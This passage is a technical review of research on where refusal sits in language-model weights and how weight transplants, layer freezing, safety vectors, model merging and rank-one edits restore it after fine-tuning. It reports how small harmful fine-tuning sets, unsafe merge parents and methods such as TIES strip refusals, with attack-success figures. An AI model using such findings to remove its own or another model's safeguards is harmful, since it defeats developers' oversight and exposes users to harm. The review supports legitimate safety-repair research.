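Scaling a few components makes most sense if specific parts of the network produce refusal. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) tested this by transplanting weights from a safety-trained model into a matching model without that training. They used two pairs of models, one based on Qwen and one on Llama, and chose harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered. Any refusal by the hybrid model therefore came from the transplanted weights.

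In all six comparisons, transplanting the MLP weights produced at least 2.7 times as many refusals as transplanting the attention weights. On a larger set of 100 harmful prompts, the Qwen hybrid refused 61 with the MLP weights and 8 with the attention weights. But it also refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts with the MLP weights, compared with 2 with the attention weights. The team chose harmless prompts that were likely to provoke over-refusal, so 33 per cent is not the model's ordinary rate.

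This doesn't mean that an individual MLP weight matters more than an individual attention weight, since the MLP blocks contain about seven times as many weights as the attention parts in the Qwen pair and about four times as many in the Llama pair. Refusal also wasn't tightly concentrated within the MLP weights. When the team transplanted four layers at a time, layers 8 to 11 produced the most refusals, but only 13 on the 100 prompts. The other groups each produced between 4 and 11.

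Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, tested whether locating refusal in a model makes it possible to protect it there. They fine-tuned six chat models from four families on 100 harmful examples, which nearly eliminated refusals. They then ran each damaged model alongside the original and, one layer at a time, replaced the damaged model's internal vectors with the original's. Replacing them in early layers did little, but refusals returned abruptly at a certain depth. In Llama-3.1-8B, this happened at around layers 15 to 17 of 32.

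Freezing the layers up to that depth during the same fine-tuning did not protect the models, so the same training examples could remove refusals through different layers. With layers 0 to 17 frozen, the Llama model refused at most 1 per cent of harmful prompts after fine-tuning, compared with 92 to 96 per cent before. The other five models, each frozen up to its own measured depth, refused at most 3 per cent. In Llama, the depth at which the original's vectors restored refusals rose to layer 27 or 28. As the team froze more of the network, the total update fell to 55 per cent of its unrestricted size, but the average change in each matrix still being trained rose to 157 per cent.

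Freezing still helped in some ways. In all six models, a judge model rated fewer replies unsafe with the freeze, while freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network had almost no such effect. For OLMo-2-13B, 23 to 63 per cent of replies were rated unsafe with the freeze, compared with 89 to 95 per cent without it. Many of the safer replies contained a legal or ethical warning but no standard refusal phrase. Freezing also preserved Llama's refusals when the training data contained only a handful of harmful examples, so it could protect a customer whose data accidentally includes a few. The two OLMo models were a partial exception to the main result, as they still refused 33 to 96 per cent of harmful prompts when only the last one or two layers could change.

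When ordinary fine-tuning weakens refusals, the effect seems to appear late in the network. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, gave Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training, then fine-tuned all its weights on 100 harmless instructions. Attack success rose from 0 to 59.6 per cent. The team converted the internal vector after each layer into scores for possible next tokens, as if that layer were the last. In the safe model, the scores for refusal words overtook those for compliance words in the late layers. After the harmless fine-tuning, the scores for refusal words still rose, but those for compliance words rose earlier and further.

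Other results suggest that much of the model's safety training survived. Ten safety examples were enough to bring attack success back to zero. Without any change to the weights, starting each reply with a refusal phrase lowered it from 59.6 to 2.1 per cent, although a reply that starts this way is likely to continue as a refusal anyway. Guo and colleagues also recovered 96.9 per cent of the original refusal margin by copying the last layer's vector from the safe model. This is weak evidence about where the safety behaviour is located, because that vector goes almost directly to the output, so copying it nearly copies the safe model's answer.

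A better clue to location is how sensitive refusals had become to small changes in the weights. Guo and colleagues estimated each matrix's sensitivity in its most sensitive direction, using the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix, which is built from gradients of the log-probability of a refusal. Harmless fine-tuning increased this value 11.2 times in the last layer's down-projection. In a comparable model trained on science questions, the corresponding value for correct answers rose only 1.2 times.

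*Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) describes a similar loss in five models after harmful fine-tuning. The probability of opening with a refusal fell from 0.52–0.92 to 0.03–0.07, and words of agreement and fragments of code replaced refusal words as the leading candidates in the late layers. Those layers may still have carried a refusal signal, since it could remain even if refusal words scored below other candidates.

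The models also seem to keep their ability to recognise harmful requests. Lee and colleagues trained a simple classifier to separate harmful from harmless prompts using an original model's internal vectors, and it still ranked the prompts well when applied to the damaged versions. Base models, which had no safety training, separated the same prompts almost as well. Pre-training apparently provides most of the recognition, and safety training links it to refusal. If fine-tuning has only weakened that link, or strengthened a rival signal, scaling up the refusal heads might restore refusal without retraining. Neither Guo and colleagues nor Chu and colleagues tested this.

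### Why separate effects do not add up

Choosing components to scale by testing each one separately and combining the best can fail, because their separate effects may not add up to their combined effect. When Zong and colleagues transplanted the seven groups of MLP layers in the Qwen pair one at a time, they counted a total of 47 refusals on a set of 30 prompts, but only 27 when they transplanted all seven together. In the Llama pair, on a different set of 30 prompts, the separate transplants produced a total of 3 refusals, while transplanting all the groups together produced 21.

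The way refusals are counted can explain much of this, even if no group alters the effect of another. If several groups each cause a refusal of the same prompt, the separate tests count that prompt several times. Small contributions can also go uncounted until they combine. If a prompt's margin is −2.5 and each of three groups adds 1, no single group causes a refusal, but all three together do.

Other results are harder to explain by counting. On one set of 30 harmful prompts, a Qwen hybrid with six of the seven groups refused 24. Adding the last group reduced this to 19 and raised refusals of harmless prompts from 9 to 11 out of 30, although that group on its own had led to two refusals of harmful prompts. On the larger set of 100, refusals fell only from 64 to 61, which could easily be chance. The search also favoured partial sets, because at each step it added whichever group scored best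 on the same prompts.

Chu and colleagues found a much larger reversal in Llama-3-8B when they tested it with ADV-LLM, an attack in which a language model learns to write jailbreaks.

| Components scaled up | Attack success |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| Detection heads | 63% |
| Refusal heads | 46% |
| Safety neurons | 77% |
| Detection and refusal heads | 11% |
| All three | 73% |

The three changes reduced attack success by 23, 40 and 9 percentage points when made separately. If these effects added up, scaling all three components together would have reduced attack success to 14 per cent, but the actual rate was 73 per cent. Scaling the safety neurons helped on its own but undid most of the benefit when the team combined it with scaling the heads. In Llama-2, by contrast, scaling all three reduced attack success from 90 to 1 per cent.

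Attack success is a count, so a continuous measure gives a cleaner test of interaction. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) uses one on a task unrelated to safety, in which a model has to complete a sentence with the correct one of two names. Three attention heads are mainly responsible for this choice, and eight others serve as backups. Removing the three main heads changed the model's preference for the correct name by only 0.28, because the backups made up for most of the loss. Removing all eleven changed it by 1.30, almost twice the sum of the effects of removing each head alone (0.67). For a random set of the same size, the combined effect was approximately equal to the sum of the separate effects.

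For two components, the simplest formula that allows for interaction is

change in margin ≈ c₁(α₁ − 1) + c₂(α₂ − 1) + c₁₂(α₁ − 1)(α₂ − 1)

A test that changes only one component leaves the other multiplier at 1, which makes the last term zero. Separate tests can therefore measure c₁ and c₂ but not c₁₂, however many prompts they use. Llama-3-8B has 1,024 attention heads, which form 523,776 pairs, and larger groups and neurons add more combinations. Testing them all is impractical, but an engineer can at least test the set of components she intends to rescale, with every multiplier at its final value.

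She would also have to repeat that test after any further training, because fine-tuning can change how much a component contributes and how it interacts with others. Chu and colleagues did not examine whether the heads and neurons they found keep their roles after fine-tuning. The multipliers that made a company's model stricter might be wrong for the model's next update.

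## Adding and blending parameter sets

An engineer can also treat all of a model's weights as one long list of numbers and combine it with another such list, without searching for the right heads and neurons to scale. Most research on this concerns repair, which means restoring refusals that a chat model lost in fine-tuning while keeping the new skill. The methods range from using one coefficient for the whole model to using separate coefficients for each layer or direction.

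### Going part of the way back

The method with the least freedom blends the fine-tuned model with the safe original:

W = (1 − λ)W(safe) + λW(tuned) = W(safe) + λΔW(task)

Blending in this way only shrinks the fine-tuning update, by half at λ = 0.5, and puts nothing new into the weights.

In *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging*, Farn, Su and colleagues (2024) tested this on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which they fine-tuned with LoRA for four tasks. They chose λ by task performance on held-out data, without considering safety. The original model's attack success rate was 1.22 per cent.

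| Task | Task score, original | Fine-tuned | Blended | Attack success, fine-tuned | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 14.80% | 6.38% |
| Medical advice | 0.52 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 38.85% | 4.06% |
| Writing code | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 11.67% | 4.27% |
| Using software tools | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 3.45% | 2.44% |

Blending kept all of the task improvement and undid much of the damage to safety. The medical score measures how closely a reply resembles a reference answer, so it could stay high even if accuracy fell, but the code score comes from a standard programming test.

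Halving an update removes most of its harm and none of its benefit, partly because log-odds, rather than percentages, change roughly linearly with the size of the update. In the medical case, attack success rates of 1.22 and 38.85 per cent correspond to log-odds of −4.39 and −0.45. The midpoint of the log-odds is −2.42, or about 8 per cent, whereas the midpoint of the percentages is about 20. The measured rate was below 8 per cent, so the linear change in log-odds explains only part of the recovery.

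In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the blend was safer than both the models it came from. Attack success was 5.85 per cent in the original, 9.79 per cent after medical fine-tuning and 1.92 per cent in the blend. This could not happen if safety rose or fell steadily from one model to the other, so an engineer can't assume that a blend will behave like something between the two.

Farn and colleagues also tried SLERP, which moves between two sets of weights along an arc instead of a straight line. On the medical task, attack success was 24.27 per cent with SLERP, six times the rate with the plain blend. This difference is hard to explain if they applied SLERP to the full weights, because a model and its fine-tuned copy point in nearly the same direction, so the arc almost coincides with the line. Some of the difference may come from the two methods using different values of λ, but attack success also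 rose faster with λ under SLERP.

### Adding a safety vector

A blend with the original can restore refusals only by giving up some of the task update. Adding a safety vector leaves the task update in place and moves the weights in a new direction. Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024), in *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, introduced the best-known version, RESTA, which the repair experiments described earlier used as a comparison:

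W = W(tuned) + γS

S is the safety vector and γ is its coefficient. Bhardwaj and colleagues derived S from a deliberately unsafe copy of the model. They did this because developers usually train for safety and helpfulness together, so the update from that training would contain both.

Their argument for adding S assumes that fine-tuning does two things at once. It makes the desired change, and it also moves the weights some distance c backwards along the safety vector:

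W(tuned) = W(ideal) − cS, so W(tuned) + γS = W(ideal) + (γ − c)S

If γ equals c, the repair is exact. A smaller γ leaves some of the damage, and a larger one overcorrects. The engineer does not know c, and Bhardwaj and colleagues used γ = 0.5 for every model.

They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on five datasets, three of instructions (in Chinese, Hindi and English), one of programming and one of mathematics. Adding the vector cut the average attack success rate across these datasets and three existing sets of harmful requests from 18.6 to 6.2 per cent after LoRA fine-tuning, and from 9.2 to 1.6 per cent after fine-tuning of all the weights. The fully fine-tuned models' task scores changed by no more than a point. The LoRA models lost slightly more, with the programming score falling from 15.85 to 14.63. The vector came from English examples but also cut attack success on Vietnamese requests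 by about half in the LoRA models, from 53.6 to 27.4 per cent, still above the original model's 10.2.

A vector made from one unsafe copy contains everything that the copy learned, including habits unrelated to safety, such as the length and layout of its answers. Fierro and Roger, in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* (2025), deal with this by fine-tuning two copies of a model on opposite behaviours and subtracting one from the other:

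W + α(W₊ − W₋)

Suppose each round of training adds a shared change h, while the behaviour adds b in one copy of the model and −b in the other. Subtracting one change from the other gives (b + h) − (−b + h) = 2b, so the shared change cancels. Any unintended difference between the two rounds of training stays in the vector. Fierro and Roger used such vectors mainly to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and found that the vectors could also restore some of the refusals lost in fine-tuning for a task.

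### Fitting the vector to the model

RESTA's single coefficient worked much less reliably when other researchers tried it on newer models. *EnchTable* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares RESTA with its own method on three publicly available versions of Llama-3-8B, each specialised for a different field. The EnchTable figures are for a version of the method that changes only MLP weights.

| Specialised model | Attack success, unrepaired | RESTA | EnchTable | Task score, unrepaired | RESTA | EnchTable |
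|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | 80.2% | 2.0% | 1.9% | 67.4% | 61.6% | 64.4% |
| Mathematics | 47.1% | 4.2% | 0.6% | 59.7% | 44.3% | 59.6% |
| Medicine | 8.3% | 23.3% | 0.2% | 73.7% | 61.7% | 73.8% |

RESTA restored the safety of the first two models, but they lost some skill. It made the medical model worse at medicine and almost three times as likely to answer harmful requests. TSVM, another merging method, failed on the medical model in much the same way, with an attack success rate of 23.9 per cent. So a safety vector that helps one model may harm another derived from the same base.

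EnchTable changes layer i by

Wᵢ + α · e^(−sᵢ) · Sᵢ, with α = β · ‖ΔW(task)‖ / ‖S‖

The bars denote overall size, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. α therefore depends on the size of the safety vector relative to the task update, and with the default β of 0.1, the addition is at most a tenth the size of the update. Wu, Li and colleagues chose β by trying several values.

The second multiplier, e^(−sᵢ), differs from layer to layer. To compute sᵢ, EnchTable splits both the safety vector and the task update into simple components, each of which maps one input direction to one output direction, and keeps the strongest half. If the two sets of components have unrelated directions, sᵢ is zero and the layer gets the full addition. The more they overlap, the larger sᵢ is. An sᵢ of 0.5 reduces the addition to 61 per cent of its full size, and an sᵢ of 2 reduces it to 14 per cent.

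Wu, Li and colleagues present the scaling as protection against a safety vector that is too large. In their own test on the programming model, however, the vector seems to have been too small. When they added it without scaling, the task score stayed at exactly 67.4 per cent and attack success at about 80 per cent, so it had practically no effect. With scaling, attack success fell to 2.9 per cent in the version that changes only attention weights. The layer multipliers can never exceed 1, so α must have made the vector considerably larger. Small vectors probably also explain why RESTA barely affected two other models in the study, where attack success went from 64.8 to 64.5 per cent and from 27.3 to 27.6 per cent.

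The MLP version altered only the middle eight layers, because the team left out the first 12 and last 12 to save memory. Attention-only repairs also reduced attack success in models from two other families, from 32.4 to 5.4 per cent in a Qwen model and from 64.8 to 15.0 per cent in a Mistral model.

An engineer can also filter the safety vector by direction, keeping only the parts that seem relevant to refusal. Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *LSSF*, ran 128 harmful requests and their refusals through the safe model. In each weight matrix, they found the output directions u₁, u₂, and so on, along which the results varied most. They then added only the part of the safety vector that writes along the first r of these:

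W + PS, with P = a₁²u₁u₁ᵀ + … + aᵣ²uᵣuᵣᵀ

If every weight a is 1, P removes whatever lies outside the chosen directions. Larger weights strengthen the leading directions, and because each weight is squared, a₁ = 2.5 multiplies the first direction by 6.25. A threshold η sets r separately for each matrix by requiring the chosen directions to account for a certain share of the variation, measured by its entropy.

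Zhou, Qiu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to classify news stories, using data that included harmful examples. The model then refused only 4 per cent of the harmful requests in one test. RESTA raised the refusal rate to 51 per cent but reduced classification accuracy from 86 to 69 per cent. LSSF raised it to 100 per cent and reduced accuracy only to 85 per cent. On a Qwen model, RESTA did almost as well as LSSF, with a refusal rate of 99 per cent and no loss of accuracy, so the benefit of filtering depends on the model.

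In a further experiment, Zhou, Qiu and colleagues trained the original version of the same Llama model on jailbreak examples. This raised refusals on that test from 87 to 98 per cent, but it cut the model's score on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 68.3 to 20.0 and its score for following instructions from 81.7 to 35.0. Adding only the part of this update that the filter kept gave the same 98 per cent refusal rate, with scores of 68.5 and 81.9. The full update did not change the model's score on the MMLU exam, so the training probably disrupted how the model answered more than what it knew. Most of that disruption lay outside the directions the filter kept, whether or not those directions form a true "safety subspace".

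### Blending only some layers

Djuhera, Kadhe and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMERGE*, leave most of a fine-tuned model alone. They train two LoRAs on the same chat model, one for the task and one on harmful requests paired with safe replies, and blend them only in layers where the task LoRA seems to have drifted from safety. The steps for layer i are:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the chat model's to get Vᵢ, which represents the changes that made the model a safe assistant.
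2. Multiply the task update ΔWᵢ by Cᵢ = VᵢVᵢᵀ/‖Vᵢ‖, which emphasises the output directions that those changes used most.
3. Compute the cosine between ΔWᵢ and CᵢΔWᵢ. A low value means that the task update mostly pushes the output in other directions.
4. If the cosine is below a threshold τ, replace the task update with αΔWᵢ + (1 − α)ΔWᵢ(safe). Otherwise, leave it as it is.

The method worked best with thresholds between 0.65 and 0.75 and α at 0.7 or 0.8, so the affected layers kept most of their task update. It changed 29 of the 64 LoRA updates in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows results after fine-tuning on school mathematics, with attack success measured on the DirectHarm benchmark.

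| Version | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | Attack success | Qwen-2-7B, mathematics | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 73.80% | 11.3% | 58.38% | 18.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 78.24% | 28.3% | 70.13% | 25.3% |
| RESTA | 74.20% | 11.9% | 60.73% | 18.8% |
| Merged with the original | 77.10% | 13.5% | 69.30% | 17.4% |
| Fine-tuned with added safety examples | 77.40% | 12.5% | 72.69% | 13.7% |
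| SafeMERGE | 78.50% | 8.8% | 72.90% | 8.2% |

In both models, RESTA's two scores are close to those of the original chat model, which suggests that the repair mostly undid the fine-tuning. SafeMERGE preserved the new skill and gave better safety than the original chat model had.

Some of that safety came from the safety LoRA, which had more safety to contribute than the original chat model did. It had brought attack success down to between 6 and 7 per cent in both models before any blending. The row for merging with the original may also be an unfair test of Farn and colleagues' method, because the formula given for it adds half of the chat model's weights to the full fine-tuned weights, so the shares add up to 1.5 instead of 1. Djuhera and colleagues also seem to have chosen τ and α on the same mathematics and safety tests that they report, though SafeMERGE did well on a second safety benchmark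 too.

The choice of layers to blend matters a great deal. When Djuhera and colleagues selected layers by the distance between the updates instead of the angle, attack success in Llama fell only to 17.4 per cent, and its mathematics score dropped to 42.1, over 30 points below that of the chat model before any fine-tuning. Blending the wrong layers can evidently do more harm than using either parameter set alone.

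### How behaviour changes along the way

Each of these methods has at least one number that an engineer could adjust, and in the tests that varied such a number, average safety changed gradually. In Farn and colleagues' blends, attack success rose steadily as λ moved from the original model towards the fine-tuned one, and the best balance was at a λ of about 0.5 to 0.6. In Zhou, Qiu and colleagues' tests, refusals became more frequent as they kept more directions or gave the leading ones more weight. Djuhera and colleagues found that safety improved as they adjusted τ to include more layers in the blend, and that eight layers were enough for a substantial gain.

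The average over hundreds of requests can change smoothly even if the model switches abruptly from answering to refusing each one, as long as the switches happen at different coefficients. The order in which the model starts refusing requests matters more to the security company than the shape of the curve, but these studies plot only averages.

Problems tend to appear when the coefficient goes beyond the range covered by training or tuning. Bhardwaj and colleagues found that the task score of one RESTA model stayed close to its starting value until γ reached about 1, by which time the model was as safe as the original Llama-2. In EnchTable, the programming score fell steadily as β rose, while attack success fell only until β reached about 0.12. Raising β further made the model less safe as well as worse at programming, and by about 0.14 attack success had passed the level of Meta's own safety-trained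 Llama-3. In Jain and colleagues' small model, by contrast, values of α above 1 still helped.

The limits of γ = 1 and β = 0.12 are in different units. A γ of 1 adds the safety vector at the length it had after training, while a β of 0.12 adds a vector about an eighth as long as the task update. If the safety vector were already an eighth as long as the task update, the two settings would make the same change, apart from EnchTable's layer multipliers. Coefficients from two studies can therefore be compared only if both studies report the lengths of the updates.

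The main comparisons in these papers don't measure over-refusal. They measure mathematics, programming, medicine and general knowledge, and those scores would hardly change if the model began refusing harmless questions about medicines or computer security. The omission matters less for a blend with the original model, because a developer can measure the original's over-refusal in advance, although a blend doesn't always behave like something between the two models. It matters more for a safety vector, which can take the model well beyond any version the developer has tested.

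### Unsafe parents and conflicting signs

Developers also merge models for reasons unrelated to safety, for example to combine a chat model with one that is good at mathematics. In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment: One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch* (2024), Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues reported that a merged model can take on the unsafe behaviour of one parent even if the others are safe. To address this, they chose the merging coefficients using safety data as well as task data.

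The straight-line model of refusal shows how one parent can outweigh several others. If model i's update has coefficient λᵢ and changes a request's refusal margin by gᵢ at full strength, the merge changes the margin by

λ₁g₁ + λ₂g₂ + λ₃g₃

Suppose two safe models each have g = 2, an unsafe one has g = −6, and each of the three gets a coefficient of one third. The weighted sum is −0.67, so the merged model is more likely than the common base model to answer the harmful request. Although two of the three models are safe, the unsafe one's effect is larger than theirs combined.

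In practice, a merged model's safety often falls between that of the two models it was made from. In *LED-Merging*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) combined Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on which 21.5 per cent of attacks succeeded, with a programming model on which 61.25 per cent did. When they simply added the two models' weight updates, 38 per cent of attacks on the merged model succeeded.

One popular explanation for bad merges is that the updates have opposite signs in many places and cancel out. TIES-Merging, which Yadav and colleagues introduced in 2023, tries to resolve these conflicts in three steps:

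1. Trim. In each update, keep only the largest entries, typically the top 20 per cent, and set the rest to zero.
2. Elect a sign. For each weight, add up the remaining entries from all the updates. The sign of the total is the elected sign.
3. Average. Discard the entries with the other sign, average those that remain, and add the result to the base model with a single coefficient.

Trimming removes four-fifths of an update's entries but does relatively little damage. If the entries are normally distributed, the largest fifth contain about 65 per cent of the total squared size, so the trimmed update has a cosine of about 0.81 with the original. The sign election step is more likely to threaten safety. Suppose a mathematics update raises a weight by 0.04 and a safety update lowers it by 0.02. Plain averaging would raise the weight by 0.01, so safety training would still have some influence.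 TIES elects the positive sign, discards the safety entry and raises the weight by the full 0.04. Wherever two updates have opposite signs, TIES keeps only the larger entry, and a short round of safety training will often produce the smaller one.

The experiments do not show that sign election protects safety. Ma and colleagues compared TIES with plain addition in seven merges across three model families. On one safety benchmark, HarmBench, attack success was higher with TIES in six merges and the same in the other. On a second, SORRY-Bench, it was higher in all seven. When Djuhera and colleagues used TIES inside SafeMERGE, it reduced attack success on a Llama-2 model trained on mathematics to 5.8 per cent, compared with 7.5 for linear blending. In their other tests, the models lost much of what they had gained from fine-tuning, and some became more harmful. Wu, Li and colleagues found that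 TIES made all three specialised Llama models less safe. In the Mistral model, it reduced attack success from 64.8 to 9.4 per cent, a better result than EnchTable's, but the model lost seven points in programming.

LED-Merging ignores signs and selects weights by their importance. The name stands for three steps: locate, elect and disjoint.

1. Locate. For each task, including safety, score every weight in both the base model and the fine-tuned one by |w × gradient|. This estimates how much the model's error on examples of the task would change without that weight.
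2. Elect. Keep an entry of the task's update only if its weight scores highly in both models.
3. Disjoint. If a weight is important for two or more tasks, remove its entry from all of their updates.

The merged model is the base model plus each task's remaining entries, multiplied by that task's coefficient. TIES keeps the larger update to a contested weight, whereas LED-Merging returns the weight to its value before either round of fine-tuning, even if both updates would have moved it the same way. Ma and colleagues chose the share of weights to keep by trying many combinations. The table shows their merge of Mistral-7B-Instruct with a mathematics model.

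| Version | Attack success, HarmBench | Attack success, SORRY-Bench | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct model | 54.75% | 53.11% | 50.19% |
| Mathematics model | 46.00% | 69.56% | 75.36% |
| Plain addition | 55.75% | 69.55% | 60.88% |
| TIES-Merging | 62.00% | 79.78% | 59.21% |
| LED-Merging | 16.00% | 24.22% | 50.34% |
| LED-Merging without step 3 | 63.00% | 85.33% | 72.93% |

LED-Merging's attack success rate of 16 per cent is far below that of the other merges, but the instruct model was itself unsafe on more than half of the HarmBench requests, so TIES and plain addition had little safety to preserve. LED-Merging also lost nearly all of the mathematics model's advantage, scoring 50.34 per cent against the instruct model's 50.19. It kept about a quarter of the advantage on a harder mathematics test. With Llama-3, both parents scored about 80 per cent on school mathematics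 and the LED merge scored 49.89, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's summary that the method preserves 95 per cent of performance.

It's also unclear why the merge should be so much safer than both its parents. Ma and colleagues warn that some merged models appear safe only because they can no longer follow instructions, and they leave those models out of the safety comparison. A milder version of this problem could have lowered the figure for LED-Merging. Testing for over-refusal and counting incoherent replies would help settle this.

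In the last row of the table, the merge without the disjoint step kept most of its mathematical ability but became less safe than either parent. In the Llama-3 models, the weights important for safety overlapped heavily with those important for other skills, especially in the attention layers. If this is typical, the serious conflicts occur at weights that both safety and other skills need, and counting opposite signs is a poor way to find them.

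### How much of this is only reweighting

Farn and colleagues' method is strictly rescaling, since it multiplies one existing update by one positive number. It works because the developer still has the safe original and fine-tuning has only partly hidden the effects of safety training. This is good evidence that a single coefficient can change a model's safety considerably, at least when it moves the weights between two sets that both work.

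The other successful methods add something that the fine-tuned model didn't have. With RESTA, the engineer chooses one number, γ, but a full safety vector for Llama-2-7B contains about seven billion numbers, all of which come from training. If adding the vector flips no signs, it counts as rescaling each weight, but the multipliers still come from training.

EnchTable gives a rough measure of how much that training matters. Because α adjusts for the length of the safety vector, vectors from different rounds of training enter the model at about the same size. When Wu, Li and colleagues trained a vector by ordinary fine-tuning, attack success on the programming model was still 63.7 per cent after scaling, compared with 2.9 per cent for a vector trained by the linearised fine-tuning they recommend. Training the vector for too few or too many steps also made it much less effective. Changing β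 is unlikely to make up for poor training, because a larger β would also have reduced the model's programming score further, and the poorly trained vector had already lowered it by ten points.

Developers don't have to repeat the training for each product, however. Bhardwaj and colleagues used one vector for all five of their LoRA models and another for the five fully fine-tuned ones, and Djuhera and colleagues reused each model's safety LoRA across tasks. A developer with many specialised versions of one model could train a safety vector once, and most of the remaining work would be choosing and testing coefficients. To make a version stricter than any it had trained, the developer would have to scale an existing vector past its tested range, where EnchTable's results got worse, or train a new one.

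## Whether the direction of a change matters more than its size

Training a new safety vector provides a new direction in which to move the weights, whereas adjusting a coefficient only changes how far they move. If safety depended mainly on distance, adjusting the coefficient would be enough. Most experiments can't separate direction from distance because they change both at once, but Arazzi and colleagues measured them separately.

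### Aim and distance

They started from base models, which have no safety training. For each of eight professional fields, such as medicine, law and chemistry, they trained about ten LoRA adapters on questions and answers from that field, then trained a counterpart to each on the same data plus examples of safe behaviour. Across seven models, harmful requests succeeded 69.8 per cent of the time with the plain adapters and 1.4 per cent with the counterparts. Each pair therefore gives an example of a weight change that makes an unsafe adapter safe.

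The team used these pairs to train "translators", neural networks that take the weights of an unsafe adapter and produce the weights of a safer one. Training uses no text and brings a translator's output as close as possible to the weights of the safe counterpart. The team then tested the translators on adapters left out of the training.

Let d be the step from an unsafe adapter to its safe counterpart, and p the step that the translator actually takes. Two numbers describe p:

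size = ‖p‖ / ‖d‖, direction = cos(p, d)

The team compared four translator designs. An autoencoder squeezes every correction through the same 128 numbers, and a variational autoencoder adds random noise to its corrections. A flow-matching network learns a gradual path from unsafe weights to safe ones, and a multilayer perceptron maps one directly to the other. A size of 1 means the translator moved the weights as far as the true step would have, and a cosine of 1 means it moved them straight towards the safe counterpart. In the table, progress is size times cosine, the share of the distance to the safe counterpart that the translator covered. Knowledge kept measures how closely replies to harmless questions match those of the unsafe adapter.

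| Translator | Size | Direction | Progress | Knowledge kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 0.25 | 0.07 | 2% | 83.9% |
| Flow matching | 0.23 | 0.10 | 2% | 83.9% |
| Variational autoencoder | 1.47 | 0.43 | 63% | 45.6% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 1.19 | 0.57 | 68% | 50.7% |

The autoencoder and the flow-matching network changed the weights by almost the same amount and kept the same share of knowledge, but attack success was 19 to 23 points lower with flow matching, which changed them in a more accurate direction. The perceptron's direction was also more accurate than the variational autoencoder's, and attack success was 22 to 32 points lower with the perceptron even though it changed the weights less. A larger change to the weights therefore can't explain the lower attack success in either comparison.

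Arazzi and colleagues also pooled 16 combinations of a translator and a model, and calculated how attack success varied with each number.

| | Correlation with attack success | With the other number held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | −0.51 | −0.49 |
| Size | −0.25 | +0.18 |

The last column shows partial correlations, which estimate how two quantities vary together after allowing for a third. Translators that took larger steps also tended to have better aim, with a correlation of 0.69 between the two. So even if size had no connection with attack success except through direction, we would expect a correlation of about 0.69 × (−0.51) = −0.35. The measured value of −0.25 is weaker than that, so the part left over is slightly positive. The full formula for quantities x and y, allowing for z, is

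r(x, y | z) = (r_xy − r_xz·r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

The rounded figures give about +0.16 for size, close to the reported +0.18. So among translators with equally good aim, larger steps were associated with slightly more successful attacks, if size made any difference at all.

Sixteen data points can't support much more than that. If they were independent, the 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −0.80 to +0.03 for direction and from −0.37 to +0.63 for size. These intervals overlap, and the true uncertainty is larger because the 16 points come from only four translators, which fall into two clusters. The clusters also make it impossible to say what caused the loss of knowledge. Size and direction both had a correlation of −0.91 with knowledge kept.

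The cosine is also a crude measure of whether a change leads to safer behaviour. Flow matching covered only about 2 per cent of the distance to the safe counterpart, yet it cut attack success by 22 to 51 points in the seven models. According to one of the safety judges, it made Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B safer than the perceptron did. There must be many sets of safe weights around an unsafe adapter, and a translator can reach one without moving towards the set that training produced.

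The size of a change still matters once its direction is good. Arazzi and colleagues' final design blends the outputs of the flow-matching network and the perceptron, with a separate share for each matrix. In Qwen2.5-7B, the perceptron's share for each matrix correlated at 0.85 with the relative distance between that matrix and its safe counterpart. Across all seven models, the blend reduced average attack success from about 70 to 13 per cent and lowered accuracy on harmless questions by 3.7 points. The perceptron alone lowered accuracy by 23.0 points, which the team attributes to over-refusal. The blend worked less well on 14 adapters that other people had published online, where it reduced harmful replies from 49.2 to 34.9 per cent.

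### One direction for refusal

A translator needs dozens of paired adapters for each base model. A company could do without them if a single direction worked for many models. One candidate comes from a 2024 study by Andy Arditi and others, who reported that refusal in many open chat models depends largely on one direction in the residual stream. Moving a model's internal vectors far enough along this direction makes it refuse even harmless requests, and after the direction is removed, the model seldom refuses harmful ones.

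Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *Turning the Spell Around*, used this finding to strengthen refusal by editing the weights, with a method called ROSI (rank-one safety injection). They averaged a model's internal vectors over harmful prompts and over harmless ones, using 50 pairs, and subtracted the second average from the first. Scaled to length 1, the difference is the safety direction s. ROSI then changes every matrix W that writes to the residual stream to

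W + αsw̄ᵀ

where w̄ is the average of the rows of W and α sets the strength. The update has rank one, so whatever the input, it can only move the output along s.

The next table shows four of the nine safety-trained models they tested. WildJailbreak is a collection of jailbreak prompts.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, before → after | Ordinary instructions followed | WildJailbreak attack success |
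|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B | 81.3 → 99.5% | 99.6 → 97.7% | 89.4 → 44.6% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 79.5 → 92.7% | 99.2 → 95.9% | 18.7 → 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.8 → 100% | 100 → 99.0% | 90.7 → 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 90.4 → 99.3% | 98.6 → 91.4% | 91.8 → 58.8% |

Scores on the MMLU exam changed by no more than 0.6 points in any of the nine. The improvements are large for an edit that needs no training, but the ordinary instructions are an easy test of over-refusal because few of them resemble harmful requests. The smallest model still stopped following about 7 per cent of them.

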